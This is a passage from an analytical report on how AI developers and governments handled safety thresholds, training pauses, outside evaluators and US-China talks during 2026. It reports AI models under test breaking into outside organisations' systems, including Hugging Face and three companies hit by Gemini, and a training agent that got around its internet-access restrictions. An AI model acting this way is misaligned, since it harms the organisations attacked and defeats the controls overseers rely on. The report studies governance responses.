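| Strong evidence that a competitor has a better protection which Anthropic could adopt at similar cost | Make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying |

Neither of the first two rows covers a close race with one careless competitor. If Anthropic were the leader in the running example, it could not claim a significant lead over rivals two weeks behind, and a single rival with poor safeguards would remove its duty to match the others. Anthropic could still choose to pause, as a clarification in April made explicit, but the policy would not require it to. The policy also has no separate threshold for breaking into computer networks, so the test result in the example might not trigger either commitment.

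Anthropic has kept changing the trigger. A model counts as highly capable if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed for reasons that plausibly include automated research. Doubling means two years' progress in one. If computing power and algorithms together normally increase models' effective scale ninefold each year, a doubled rate would increase it 81-fold. Anthropic clarified this threshold in April and revised it in July, when it conceded that it "has proven difficult to operationalize".

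METR, a Californian nonprofit that evaluates AI models, recently reviewed Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff. It estimated that the company was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, largely with the help of AI, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Anthropic's threshold, however, concerns overall capability and compares progress with the fastest sustained rate seen without much help from AI. Under the July revision, the threshold would not be met even if AI were speeding up research dramatically, as long as other factors were slowing progress by as much. Reasonable people could therefore disagree about whether METR's estimate puts Anthropic near its threshold.

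Critics doubt the commitments that depend on competitors. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* calls Anthropic's June offer to pause alongside its rivals "a pledge that never has to be kept, because one of them never will". The objection applies equally to the second row of the table. One reader of StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) defends the policy with a rough calculation. If things have an 80 percent chance of going well when Anthropic moves quickly and 60 percent when anyone else does, stopping alone makes a good outcome less likely. This conclusion depends on Anthropic being the safer developer, and every developer is inclined to believe that of itself.

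In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, makes a broader promise. He writes that he believes AI can be built safely and that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI, sees no explanation of why Amodei would recognise that this belief had become false and then act accordingly. The promise commits Anthropic to a drastic action but sets no test for when to take it, and the person who would have to declare the condition met runs the company that would bear the loss.

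### The threshold OpenAI reached

The clearest test of a written trigger so far involved OpenAI's Critical level for cybersecurity. On 7 August, OpenAI disclosed in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out the Critical level for its unreleased Astra model, a conclusion it had reached the night before. The steps that followed took just under four weeks.

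| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI did | Days after disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| 7 August | Disclosed the preliminary finding and paused Astra work that did not meet stricter security controls | 0 |
| 18 August | Announced a two-week pause of some training for its latest models and kept its largest planned run on hold | 11 |
| 28 August | Restarted the largest run | 21 |
| 1 September | Declared that Astra met the Critical threshold | 25 |
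| 3 September | Began releasing the model, as GPT-6 Astra, to selected customers | 27 |

The April 2025 text of the framework required OpenAI to halt further development of a Critical model until it had specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. OpenAI at first paused only the Astra activities that fell short of its new controls, which included isolated test environments, restricted access to networks and tools, stronger protection of the weights and closer monitoring. Whether OpenAI followed its rule therefore depends on whether these controls met a Critical standard. OpenAI wrote and judged the controls itself, although it promised to have government agencies and independent safety organisations test the model before release.

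OpenAI's early start was the best part of its response. Help Net Security reports that the company was following an approach it had adopted in 2025, when its models began to show advanced biological capabilities and it acted before it was certain. This approach resembles Karnofsky's buffer. If OpenAI had waited for a firm finding, it would have spent 25 days establishing a fact about its own model, even with full access and no rival disputing the result.

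In the worked comparison of three companies with a six-week window, a prepared commitment that always holds is worth 0.40V if it starts at once. If it starts on day 25, about 60 percent of the way through the window, it is worth 0.16V, less than the 0.28V from bargaining at the assumed median speed. A pausing agreement should therefore start on a finding that a capability cannot be ruled out, with a way to end the halt if further tests are reassuring. This would cause more false alarms, but losing a few days to a false alarm is acceptable when confirmation takes most of a month.

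In OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), designating Astra as past the critical threshold meant stronger safeguards during development and before release, and customers began to get the model two days later. This was consistent with the framework, which allows the release of a dangerous model with sufficient safeguards. A government that took "critical threshold" to mean a long halt would have misread the commitment.

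### Pauses that no threshold had set off

Some of the 2026 pauses followed incidents that the written thresholds did not fit well. During the summer, several companies disclosed that models under test had broken into the systems of outside organisations. The frameworks focused on what people might do with a released or stolen model, but this harm came from the companies' own testing. This is the kind of mismatch described in the running example.

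OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) attributes the August measures to one such incident and to the early evidence about Astra. The measures were therefore based partly on a written threshold, but the framework had not specified a two-week pause or which kinds of training should stop. Anthropic halted outside cyber evaluations and suspended its riskier training environments for several weeks that summer. Fortune (2026) reports that some in the industry credited an open letter that both companies had endorsed. An AI commentator known as Roon, whom many believe to be an OpenAI researcher, welcomed the pauses and added, "Next time let's do it proactively before there's any absurd loss of control events."

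OpenAI's next pause was also reactive. On 20 September an agent in a training run got around restrictions on its internet access, and OpenAI stopped that run. By 25 September, according to the Press Trust of India, the company had said it would pause all other training, evaluation and tool use by its most capable models. It gave no end date and said it would resume training when it was confident in additional safeguards. A few days later, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*, OpenAI halted the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra after its researchers raised safety concerns.

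These decisions show that companies can stop valuable work within days without a prepared rule, at least when their own systems have misbehaved and the public knows about it. But the public does not always know. According to KTVU, Google disclosed in September that its Gemini model had broken into three companies in May, and only after a newspaper inquired. Four months is longer than most of the windows considered so far, and in that time neither rivals nor governments could have responded to what Google had seen.

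Anthropic delayed training in the autumn for a different reason. On 30 November, Amodei announced that the company had put off pretraining, the first and most expensive stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. He wrote that neither an incident nor a credible concern about one had prompted the decision. Anthropic wanted to protect its weights better and to improve alignment, meaning how closely the model's behaviour matches human intentions. It will extend the delay if it is not satisfied by January.

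UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026) reports that dozens of engineers had moved from capabilities work to safety and security, and that more than 100 others were following. Anthropic had also begun to train sensitive models on isolated computer clusters. Smaller research continued, and Amodei expected it to make up for some, but by no means all, of the lost time. Six weeks is almost as long as the median time a model leads Epoch AI's index, so the delay was a real concession if the dates are right.

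The dates are the weak point because, as Tech Trenches notes, nobody outside the company saw the original schedule or will see training begin. A reader of StanislavKrym's post wondered whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining other models and would have spent the time refining them anyway. Another replied that a false announcement this public would probably prompt a whistleblower to come forward.

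The prospectus for Anthropic's share offering is somewhat better evidence of a delay than the essay. Tech Trenches reports that the prospectus, filed on 26 October, had already disclosed a delay of more than a month. Because a false statement to investors carries legal penalties, the otherwise scornful blog accepts that something was postponed. Securities law therefore provided a small part of the assurance that an auditor would provide under a pausing agreement, but the disclosure doesn't show whether the security improved.

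How much Anthropic gave up is also uncertain. Its shares closed 15.9 percent higher on the day of the announcement, according to WPXI, but an index provider was adding the stock that same day, which forced some funds to buy, so the rise cannot be attributed to the essay. Anthropic continued to release products on schedule, with new models in September and November. It may have given up more earlier in the year. By Amodei's account, it held back its Mythos model from February to June and probably lost much of a several-month lead.

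Anthropic also adopted a fixed rule on 30 November. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, the company will not use that model for research meant to make future models more capable. Safety, alignment and security work is exempt. The rule is meant to slow the cycle in which AI systems help build their successors, and Amodei calls it an experiment.

He wants Congress to require every frontier developer to wait 60 to 90 days, four to six times as long as the wait his company accepted alone. The difference is only a rough indication of how much more a company may be willing to give up when its rivals must do the same, because a proposal in an essay puts no burden on his company until it becomes law.

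The 14-day rule has a clear trigger and end, which most of the earlier promises lacked. It is less clear which research the rule covers, since work that makes a model more reliable often makes it more useful too, and Anthropic decides how to classify it. Evaluators working inside the company could check those decisions. Anthropic promised such evaluators "employee-like access" in September and has begun to work with them, and OpenAI made the same promise. thezvi writes that neither company has given the full access it promised, partly because both have intellectual property to protect, though both have given more access than before. But even willing companies needed weeks to arrange partial access, and a halt agreed in a crisis would require such access from the first day.

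### Stopping alone and stopping together

Companies acting alone kept moderately burdensome promises, such as ASL-3, and acted quickly when their own models alarmed them. Anthropic withdrew the promise that might have required it to stop altogether. There are too few cases to tell whether the worked comparison was right to assume that a commitment holds half the time. They do suggest that a commitment's reliability depends heavily on how burdensome it is, so a good record on testing and security is weak evidence that a company would honour a six-month halt.

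A coordinated pause under Alaga and Schuett's scheme would also require a developer to stop when a competitor's model fails a test, even if the developer has found nothing wrong with its own. In 2026 the companies instead stopped only over their own models, incidents or standards, and each chose what to stop. OpenAI suspended kinds of training and tool use, while Anthropic postponed pretraining. About six weeks after OpenAI announced its September pause, Anthropic released two new models. Anthropic had not promised to wait, so this was not a breach, but a company that pauses alone should expect competitors to keep releasing models.

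These cases also don't show whether rivals would accept each other's measurements. On the day Amodei published his essay, the heads of OpenAI proposed flexible limits on how far AI may exceed human intelligence, with proof of adequate safeguards required before each step up. They suggested measuring capability by how well a model predicts the next piece of text. According to UA.News, OpenAI's chief scientist acknowledged that laboratories calculate this figure differently. This hardly matters when a company is tracking its own models, but two companies that had promised to stop at the same score would first have to agree on how to calculate it.

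## What AI companies and governments agreed under pressure in 2026

By the start of December 2026, no two frontier developers had announced an agreement on such a score or on a joint halt, though they had been under pressure for months to agree on something. In July, agents built with OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, and employees of AI companies published an open letter.

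The year is therefore a real case of developers and governments trying to agree under pressure, although nobody had established that a window in the strict sense had opened. The outcomes were of four kinds. In a *statement*, a party says what it wants or intends. A *signed text* has wording that several parties accept. A *binding duty* carries a legal penalty for breaking it. A *working arrangement* exists once people are doing what the parties agreed, whether or not the law requires it.

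### Developers and their rivals

| Date in 2026 | What happened | Kind of result |
|---|---|---|
| 12 September | Amodei proposes three steps toward slower development; Altman, Musk and Hassabis support him | Statements, with promises from Anthropic and OpenAI to admit outside evaluators |
| 15 October | Anthropic announces that six outside evaluators have employee-level access | Working arrangement between one developer and one evaluator |
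| 22 November | OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, calls for shared measures of AI progress | Statement |
| 30 November | Amodei proposes a law built on five principles; OpenAI proposes limits on capability | Statements |

In his September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei proposed that companies admit *embedded evaluators*, outsiders who work inside a company with nearly as much access as an employee. Democratic governments and the industry would then govern the pace of AI together, and the United States would try to coordinate with China on safety while keeping its export controls. Anthropic promised only the first step, the only one it could take without the consent of a rival or a government.

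Altman replied, "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier" (Republic World, *'I Love Technology but I Love People More'*), and promised that OpenAI would admit evaluators too. According to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also backed the proposal. They could agree this quickly because supporting a slower pace in general commits a company to very little. They did not agree on how much to slow down or who would do so first, and their interests conflict on both questions. Their general support still led to the antitrust lawsuit.

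Anthropic took 33 days to provide the access it had promised. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that six METR employees received company hardware, office space and about the same access to internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors. METR can publish its findings without approval, though Anthropic can require narrow redactions. METR can publicly dispute those redactions as long as it does not reveal what they cover.

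Publication had been the main obstacle. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, both Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, because they feared for their trade secrets. But the same fact can be both a trade secret and evidence that a model is dangerous. Anthropic responded by creating three tiers of access. In the lowest, evaluators investigate narrow questions and need approval to publish. In the middle tier, they see more and can publish without approval. METR is in the highest, although even there Anthropic withholds customer data, legally privileged information and the architecture of its models.

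The 33 days are useful for planning a coordinated pause. Both sides wanted this arrangement, it covered a single company, and talks may well have begun before the essay appeared. The same process would leave nine days of a six-week window. OpenAI had still not presented its own plan for evaluators when Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic laisse six experts examiner Claude de l'intérieur, mais impose des limites* appeared in October. A common auditor like the one Alaga and Schuett propose would need such access at every developer, on terms similar enough to compare their models. For now the companies choose their own evaluators, which some experts consider a threat to the evaluators' independence.

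### The two proposals of 30 November

Amodei's second essay developed the general call for slower development into an outline for a federal law that would cover only frontier companies. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* summarises its five principles. Companies would assess a model's risks whenever they began to train it or use it internally, and would report serious incidents. Government agencies or licensed third parties would test models for biological, cybersecurity and national security risks, and for loss of control. Every frontier company would host embedded evaluators, much as large banks host resident supervisors.

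The fourth principle is the wait of 60 to 90 days, which a qualified agency could extend. It is a longer version of Anthropic's 14-day rule. Under the fifth principle, regulators would block the training or deployment of models that passed certain capability thresholds unless safety had improved to match. Amodei prefers this to a cap on computing power, but he gives no values for the thresholds.

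OpenAI's statement of the same day, by Altman and its president, Greg Brockman, is much shorter. It relies on a text-prediction measure called *perplexity*, which OpenAI considers its closest approximation to a model's IQ.

| Part of a commitment | Amodei's proposed law | OpenAI's proposed standards |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Capability thresholds set by an agency; completion of a much more capable model | Successive capability thresholds, based on perplexity and other tests |
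| Action | No training or deployment without matching safety; a wait of 60 to 90 days before using the new model to advance its successors | No progress past a threshold without sufficient safeguards |
| Check on compliance | Government or licensed testers, and embedded evaluators | Not specified |
| Consequence of breach | Regulators can block a model; companies remain liable for harm | Not specified |
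| Rule for revision | The agency can extend the wait; states can set stricter rules | Limits rise as confidence in safety and human abilities grow |

Amodei and OpenAI would both make further progress depend on better safeguards, but they differ mainly over who decides. Amodei would give a public agency the power to say no. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* has developers work together on common standards and says society must decide how far AI should surpass people, but it names no public body to make that decision.

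The wait would be easier to agree on than a joint halt because it needs no common starting date. In the running example, the leader would start waiting when it finished its model, and each rival would start about two weeks later, when it finished its own. All would lose about the same amount of time, so the order of the companies would probably not change much. A capability threshold is harder on the leader, which reaches it first and may have to stop while the others catch up. Amodei's plan includes both the wait and the threshold, and which one a company preferred would probably depend on whether it expected to lead.

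OpenAI also wrote that it increasingly makes important safety decisions without knowing whether other laboratories follow comparable standards, a problem that bargaining theory predicts. In response, it published its own progress on perplexity, although the figure is competitively sensitive. Anthropic had likewise started to admit evaluators and adopted a shorter version of the wait before it asked Congress to impose both on everyone. These steps make the proposals more credible, but each company is also recommending a common rule that it has already begun to follow. The main dispute in further talks may therefore be over whose rule becomes the standard.

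Neither proposal is close to a text that rivals could sign. Altman called his "a high-level idea" and said the details would matter a lot, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026).

### Developers and the American government

| Date in 2026 | What happened | Kind of result |
|---|---|---|
| 27 February | A Pentagon deadline for Anthropic passes | No agreement |
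| September | Trump rejects Amodei's call for a slowdown | Statement |
| 29 September | Trump and six companies sign the White House Accord on Super Intelligence | Signed text without legal force |
| 16 November | The Commerce Department tightens controls on China's access to advanced chips | Binding duty, imposed without the companies' agreement |
| 31 December | Date the signatories accepted for hiring an external auditor | Working arrangement, if they meet it |

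In early 2026, Anthropic and the Pentagon failed to agree on how the American military could use the company's models. Anthropic did not allow their use for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, while the Pentagon wanted to use them for any lawful purpose. The Pentagon gave Anthropic until 27 February to agree. Anthropic refused, and President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using its products. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon the same day.

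As in the laboratory studies, time pressure had little effect on a side that refused to compromise. Anthropic evidently preferred losing the government's business to giving up its two conditions. The government could turn to a rival, but a government that wants to stop dangerous work does not have that option, because it needs every frontier developer to comply.

In September the White House asked for much less and got it quickly. Trump signed the accord with the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia, and with Brockman for OpenAI, 17 days after Amodei's first essay. IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord* describes its four layers. Each company will have internal controls on what its models can do, including some to stop them from hacking into systems. An internal team will check that the controls work, an external auditor or evaluator will also assess them,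 and an independent board committee will receive the reports and make sure problems are fixed.

Each of the four layers operates within a single company. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that each signatory picks its own auditor and that there is no common method of testing, though the companies agreed to meet regularly to develop standards. In the running example, the leader's board would probably learn of the test result sooner than it would without the accord. But the accord contains no trigger that would require the leader to halt, and it does not require the leader to tell its rivals or the government about the result.

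Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it has no legal penalty. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* reports that several executives attended the ceremony without signing, including Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Jeff Bezos of Amazon. The missing signatures matter because Microsoft and Amazon run two of the largest cloud services, and a pause would be easier to enforce if they helped cut off computing power. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up the terms as pressing ahead, projecting optimism, and self-policing.

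The auditors may be the most useful part of the accord, because a company that has one in place by the new year will have done some of the slowest work before it needs a halt. The text also says that "it may make sense to codify these steps" in law later.

### What had become law by December

Congress had enacted none of the main proposals. In October, no federal law specifically required AI companies to report safety incidents or dangerous capabilities to the government, according to Lee and Hedlin in *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA*. Two bills that would have changed this, the AI Incident Reporting Act and the FRONTIER Act, had stalled. The administration's new Super Intelligence Force was working on ways for companies to report breaches and hacks, but it is not a regulator, so another body would have to make its recommendations enforceable.

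Some states had binding rules. California's SB 53, adopted in 2025, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents to the state. It predates the pressure of 2026, so it counts as preparation rather than a response to that year's incidents. The federal measures that took effect were narrower. An executive order signed on the day of the accord directed agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" and to propose a definition within 60 days. The November chip rules bind sellers and data centres, and restrict China rather than American developers.

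A federal law also needs an agency able to apply it. Amodei suggests that the Commerce Department's testing centre, CAISI, might set the thresholds. Lee and Hedlin put its annual budget at $15 million, compared with almost $90 million for the British AI Security Institute, even though American developers released 59 notable models in 2025 and British developers released one.

The midterm elections of 3 November improved the chances of a law, though perhaps not by enough. Rob Wiblin, who hosts the *80,000 Hours* podcast and favours strong regulation, counts at least 250 Democratic seats in the next House and 56 in the Senate. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, he writes that supporters could probably find the 60 Senate votes needed to end debate. Overriding a veto would take 67 senators and 290 representatives, so even if every Democrat voted for the bill, it would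 need 11 Republican senators and about 40 Republican representatives.

Wiblin expects narrower measures to have a better chance, such as stronger security for model weights, protection for whistleblowers and a duty to report incidents to Congress. These are mostly the parts of a commitment that are useful whatever the danger turns out to be. With a duty to report, officials in the running example would hear about the leader's test promptly but would still need authority to act on it.

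### The United States and China

| Date | What happened | Kind of result |
|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | Presidents Biden and Xi agree in California to hold talks on AI | Statement |
| 14 May 2024 | Officials meet in Geneva | One meeting, no agreed text |
| 16 November 2024 | Biden and Xi affirm in Lima that humans must control decisions to use nuclear weapons | Statement |
| May 2026 | Trump and Xi discuss an AI dialogue in Beijing | Nothing formalised |
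| 25 September 2026 | The White House announces a dialogue and a channel for AI incidents after a summit in Washington | Separate statements by each government |
| 19–20 November 2026 | Trump and Xi meet in Shenzhen; an American official describes an understanding on military AI | Statement, mainly by one side |

The American and Chinese governments held their first talks on AI six months after agreeing to hold them. In Geneva, each explained its view of the risks, and China also objected to American restrictions on its AI industry, according to Pakistan Today's *China, US engage in in-depth, professional and constructive exchanges on AI* (2024). No second round followed before the American administration changed in January 2025. The Lima statement was more specific than anything that came out of the Geneva talks, because it named one decision that no machine may make. It did not require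 either government to change what it was doing or to admit inspectors.

The Straits Times' *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* reports that contact resumed in May 2026, but the idea of an official dialogue went no further at that point. The break-in at Hugging Face and other incidents followed over the summer. On 20 September the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that the dialogue existed and that the United States had proposed a system for the two countries to notify each other of dangerous incidents. The White House announced both five days later.

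The governments' accounts only partly overlap. The White House calls the forum the Super Intelligence Dialogue, while China's foreign ministry calls it the China-U.S. AI Dialogue. Bessent expected the talks to cover both pre-release checks on advanced systems and human authority over important decisions, but China's public summary listed neither subject.

As of 17 November, no public document named anyone to staff the U.S.-China incident channel, defined an incident that would require a warning or described what should happen after one, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Neither government appears to have announced using the channel. Officials were due to resume the dialogue in November, but it is unclear whether they held a working session apart from the presidents' summit.

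The missing threshold will be hard to write. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the technology analyst Paul Triolo suggests that a likely trigger is an AI agent getting into websites or other internet resources in either country without permission. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the two sides to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. The July break-in at Hugging Face would meet Triolo's condition but might well not meet Chan's. Triolo's trigger would produce many alerts, some of them embarrassing to the sender, while Chan's might not produce an alert until people had been hurt.

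Even a clear threshold would be of limited use to a government that didn't know what had happened. Lee and Hedlin argue that neither government currently receives the information it would need to send. American companies mostly decide for themselves what to disclose, and Google took four months to reveal the break-ins by its Gemini model. The Chinese government has wide authority over its companies, but it splits AI supervision among several agencies and has no specialised central body like CAISSI. Triolo likewise thinks both countries must first make their own companies report serious incidents. The channel therefore depends partly on the stalled American legislation.

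*Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) argues that the US and Chinese governments need to be in the habit of talking before a crisis. China's refusal of a Pentagon call in 2023 supports this argument.

**The Shenzhen understanding.** Trump and Xi met on 19 November, and Bessent described the result in two different ways on television the next day. According to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, he first said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and later that no "major military operation" should begin without a person involved. The first version would require human involvement even when a drone chooses a target, while the second would let the drone choose on its own as long as a person had ordered the operation.

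China's account was vaguer. According to *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), in the Communist Party-owned newspaper Global Times, Xi called on both sides to guard against AI's safety risks and ensure that it always stays under human control. That wording is compatible with Bessent's but does not specifically mention armed forces. Neither version would require the American military to abandon its plans. Frudd (2026) reports in *Bessent* that the Pentagon had announced a new Autonomous Warfare Command in September to expand its use of AI and drones.

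Trump said after the summit that he and Xi both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", and spoke of joint guardrails. This is a noticeable change from September. But he added that he would not accept rules that destroyed trillions of dollars of value, and his government had tightened the chip controls three days before the meeting. Guo Shan, an economist quoted in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce*, also thinks the midterm losses have made Trump less able to deliver on a promise.

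### Objections to slowing down, and to slowing down too little

Trump objects to a slowdown because he expects the race to have only one winner. At the signing of the accord, he said there would be "a winner and a loser" and probably no second place. If that is right, even a short delay could leave the United States with nothing, and no gain in safety would justify letting China get ahead. But if there is only one winner, losing control of the winning system would also do more harm, and Amodei wants time to reduce that risk.

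Bessent made a more practical argument, that AI-based attacks come from Chinese models and the best protection is for American laboratories to stay at the frontier. The first claim is wrong as a generalization, because OpenAI's own agents carried out the attack on Hugging Face. The second is stronger, because defenders need capable models to find weaknesses before attackers do. A halt that stopped defensive work would be the kind of misfit that the worked comparison counts as damage. Amodei's proposed wait exempts safety work partly for this kind of reason, though somebody would have to decide which work qualifies.

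Beijing called Amodei's September proposal a "Cold War playbook", and the Global Times described it as an attempt to hold back Chinese AI and preserve American dominance, Alberto reports. The accusation has some basis in the essay, which asks for both coordination with China and continued export controls, and warns of grave danger if China takes the lead. A Chinese official could reasonably read this as asking China to stay in second place. If American negotiators want China to accept limits, they will probably have to offer something in return, most obviously chips.

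Other critics think the proposals are too weak. Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman, and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill that would permanently ban AI too powerful for humans to control. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) cites safety experts who say Amodei's plan would not stop the most dangerous advances. A permanent ban would avoid the argument over how long a halt should last, but it would still need a test for when a system has become too powerful to control, and that threshold is at least as hard to define as the ones Karnofsky tried to write.

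Zvi Mowshowitz supports most of the five principles but doubts that companies would follow their spirit. On his blog, thezvi, he notes that Anthropic wrote one safety framework to satisfy California's law and kept its own policy alongside it, and he expects less careful companies to do worse with mandatory risk reports. He also wants Amodei to say whether he would favour an indefinite pause if every relevant party joined. If Anthropic would refuse to stop even when China and all its rivals agreed to, then it objects to the pause itself, and a treaty would not change its position.

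### Slowing down without a deal

Mowshowitz also argues that the United States does not have to wait for China, because the American lead is large enough to allow reasonable precautions and Washington has other ways to restrain Chinese developers. Amodei takes a similar position on precautions, but not on a pause. If they are right, the United States can act without concluding the most difficult of the three negotiations, and Congress could make American companies wait as soon as it had the votes.

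Chinese AI has lagged American AI by an average of seven months, so one wait of 60 to 90 days would use up roughly 30 to 40 percent of the lead if American progress stopped completely. The actual loss would be smaller, because companies could continue their research with older models. But the losses would add up if the wait applied after every major model. The lag has also been as short as four months, and a 90-day wait could use up most of that.

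Theft could matter more than either figure. Wiblin thinks it is entirely possible that the Chinese government is already stealing the weights of American models. If so, American progress also helps Chinese developers, and time spent on security may protect more of the American lead than the same time spent on a new model. A slowdown used to improve security would then shrink the lead by less than the length of the slowdown. This argument works for the slowdown Amodei describes, but it is much weaker for a long halt, during which Chinese developers could keep building on whatever they already had.

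### A shallow bargain or the opening of a long one

Pressure may have produced agreements quickly in 2026 because the parties left out the terms they would have fought over. The accord was ready 17 days after Amodei's essay, and the incident channel about ten weeks after Hugging Face disclosed the attack. The accord has no common auditor and no duty to report, and the channel has no threshold. The negotiators of the test ban also dropped a disputed term, on underground tests, but their treaty still banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water.

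Alternatively, these may be the first months of an ordinary negotiation. Between September and the end of November, the proposals came to include numbers, agencies and procedures that were missing from the first essay. Outside evaluators began work at Anthropic. Trump moved from rejecting a slowdown to talking about moderate regulation, though the election may explain that shift better than any progress in the talks.

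The lack of a deeper agreement does not show which reading is correct, because under either one nothing binding would be expected yet. Only 79 days passed between Amodei's two essays, and a trade negotiation with the median length that Lechner and Wüthrich found would have about an 8 percent chance of finishing in that time. The incident channel is not unusually late. The United States and the Soviet Union took 71 days after signing to put their hotline into service, and on the same schedule the new channel would begin work on 5 December. However, the 1963 memorandum specified the circuits and the equipment, whereas the public documents of 2026 do not even identify who will answer.

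The record between the United States and China is some evidence against the patient reading for those two countries. Nearly three years passed between the first promise to talk and the incident channel, and the talks had to restart in between. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, told a panel that the September results might already be close to the most the relationship can bear. The patient reading is more plausible for developers and their own government, since Congress could turn the accord into law without a rival's consent.

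The results in 2026 differed according to whose consent they needed. METR's access required one company and a willing evaluator, and the chip controls required one government. Both came into operation or acquired legal force. Everything that needed two rivals to accept the same obligation remained a statement or a voluntary text. Nobody can check what the same parties would have done about the same incidents without pressure, or with an agreement prepared in advance.

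The accord's signatories have until 31 December to hire auditors, Trump and Xi are expected to meet again in Miami that month, and the new Congress begins work in January. These events will help show which reading of September's shallow texts is right. If the auditors get real access and officials give the incident channel staff and a threshold, the texts will have been a beginning. If the deadline passes with little more than letters of engagement, they will look more like a way to relieve the pressure without giving anything up.
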